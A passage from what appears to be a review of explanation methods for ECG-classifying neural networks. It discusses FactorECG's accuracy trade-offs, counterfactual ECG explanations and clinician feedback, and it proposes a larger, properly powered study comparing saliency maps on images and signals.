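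This reduced accuracy only slightly. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for standard ECG diagnoses, compared with 0.96 for an ordinary deep network, and 0.90 for detecting a weakly pumping heart, compared with 0.91. The factors also showed a possible problem with the second task. Raised ST segments were among the important predictors, so the model was probably detecting some patients by signs of an acute heart attack, which would make it less suitable for screening healthy people.

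Some factors have no obvious name. One factor had a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate, but the strongest correlation any factor had with QRS duration was −0.47. FactorECG was also worse than the ordinary network at detecting left-ventricular hypertrophy, probably because it didn't always reproduce the height of the QRS spike. Its developers compared its accuracy with that of other models but did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with it.

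Counterfactuals can also show more than where the important part of a signal is. Mozolewski and colleagues built altered ECGs from real recordings of other patients and interviewed three cardiology experts about the displays. The experts gave positive initial feedback on readability, clarity and the amount of information. The study did not test whether the displays helped them predict the model's behaviour or diagnose patients.

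Explanations that use altered ECGs are also hard to keep simple. The version with the fewest changes still modified 78% of the signal on average. It produced the intended prediction in 81.3% of cases overall, but in only 13.2% for hypertrophy.

The experts' approval is compatible with the preference for maps in Beck and John's survey, since the two studies used different displays and only the survey respondents were asked to choose. In other interviews that Mozolewski and colleagues cite, clinicians liked feature-importance scores because they were easy to read at a glance, but doubted that simple sums could capture complex cases. They also worried that counterfactuals described hypothetical patients who might be irrelevant to the real one.

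### Comparing signals and images fairly

Jeyakumar and colleagues came closest to comparing images and signals under one design, but they measured only which explanations people preferred. A stronger study would test whether people understand what the model computes by asking them to predict what it will do after a stated change to the input, such as a taller spike or a faster rhythm. Some of the model's predictions should be wrong, so that the study can detect when people are rationalising its output.

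Expertise is harder to match, because an ordinary comparison would not separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the reader's experience. Researchers could use artificial images and signals and train participants until they classified both equally well without help. Both the images and the signals would need some classes that depend on a local shape and others that depend on a repeating pattern, such as stripes in an image.

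One group of participants should see no map, and another should see a map known to be correct for the model. A third group could see random highlights. To test the claim about units directly, the study could show different groups the same evidence as time points, segments or named features.

Such a study would also have to be much larger than the clinical ones. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct answers, researchers need about 360 independent answers with a map and 360 without. To show that maps improve accuracy by ten percentage points more on images than on signals, they need about 700 answers in each of four groups (images and signals, with and without a map). Several answers from one person count for less than the same number from different people, so three clinicians reading 100 ECGs each would not be enough.
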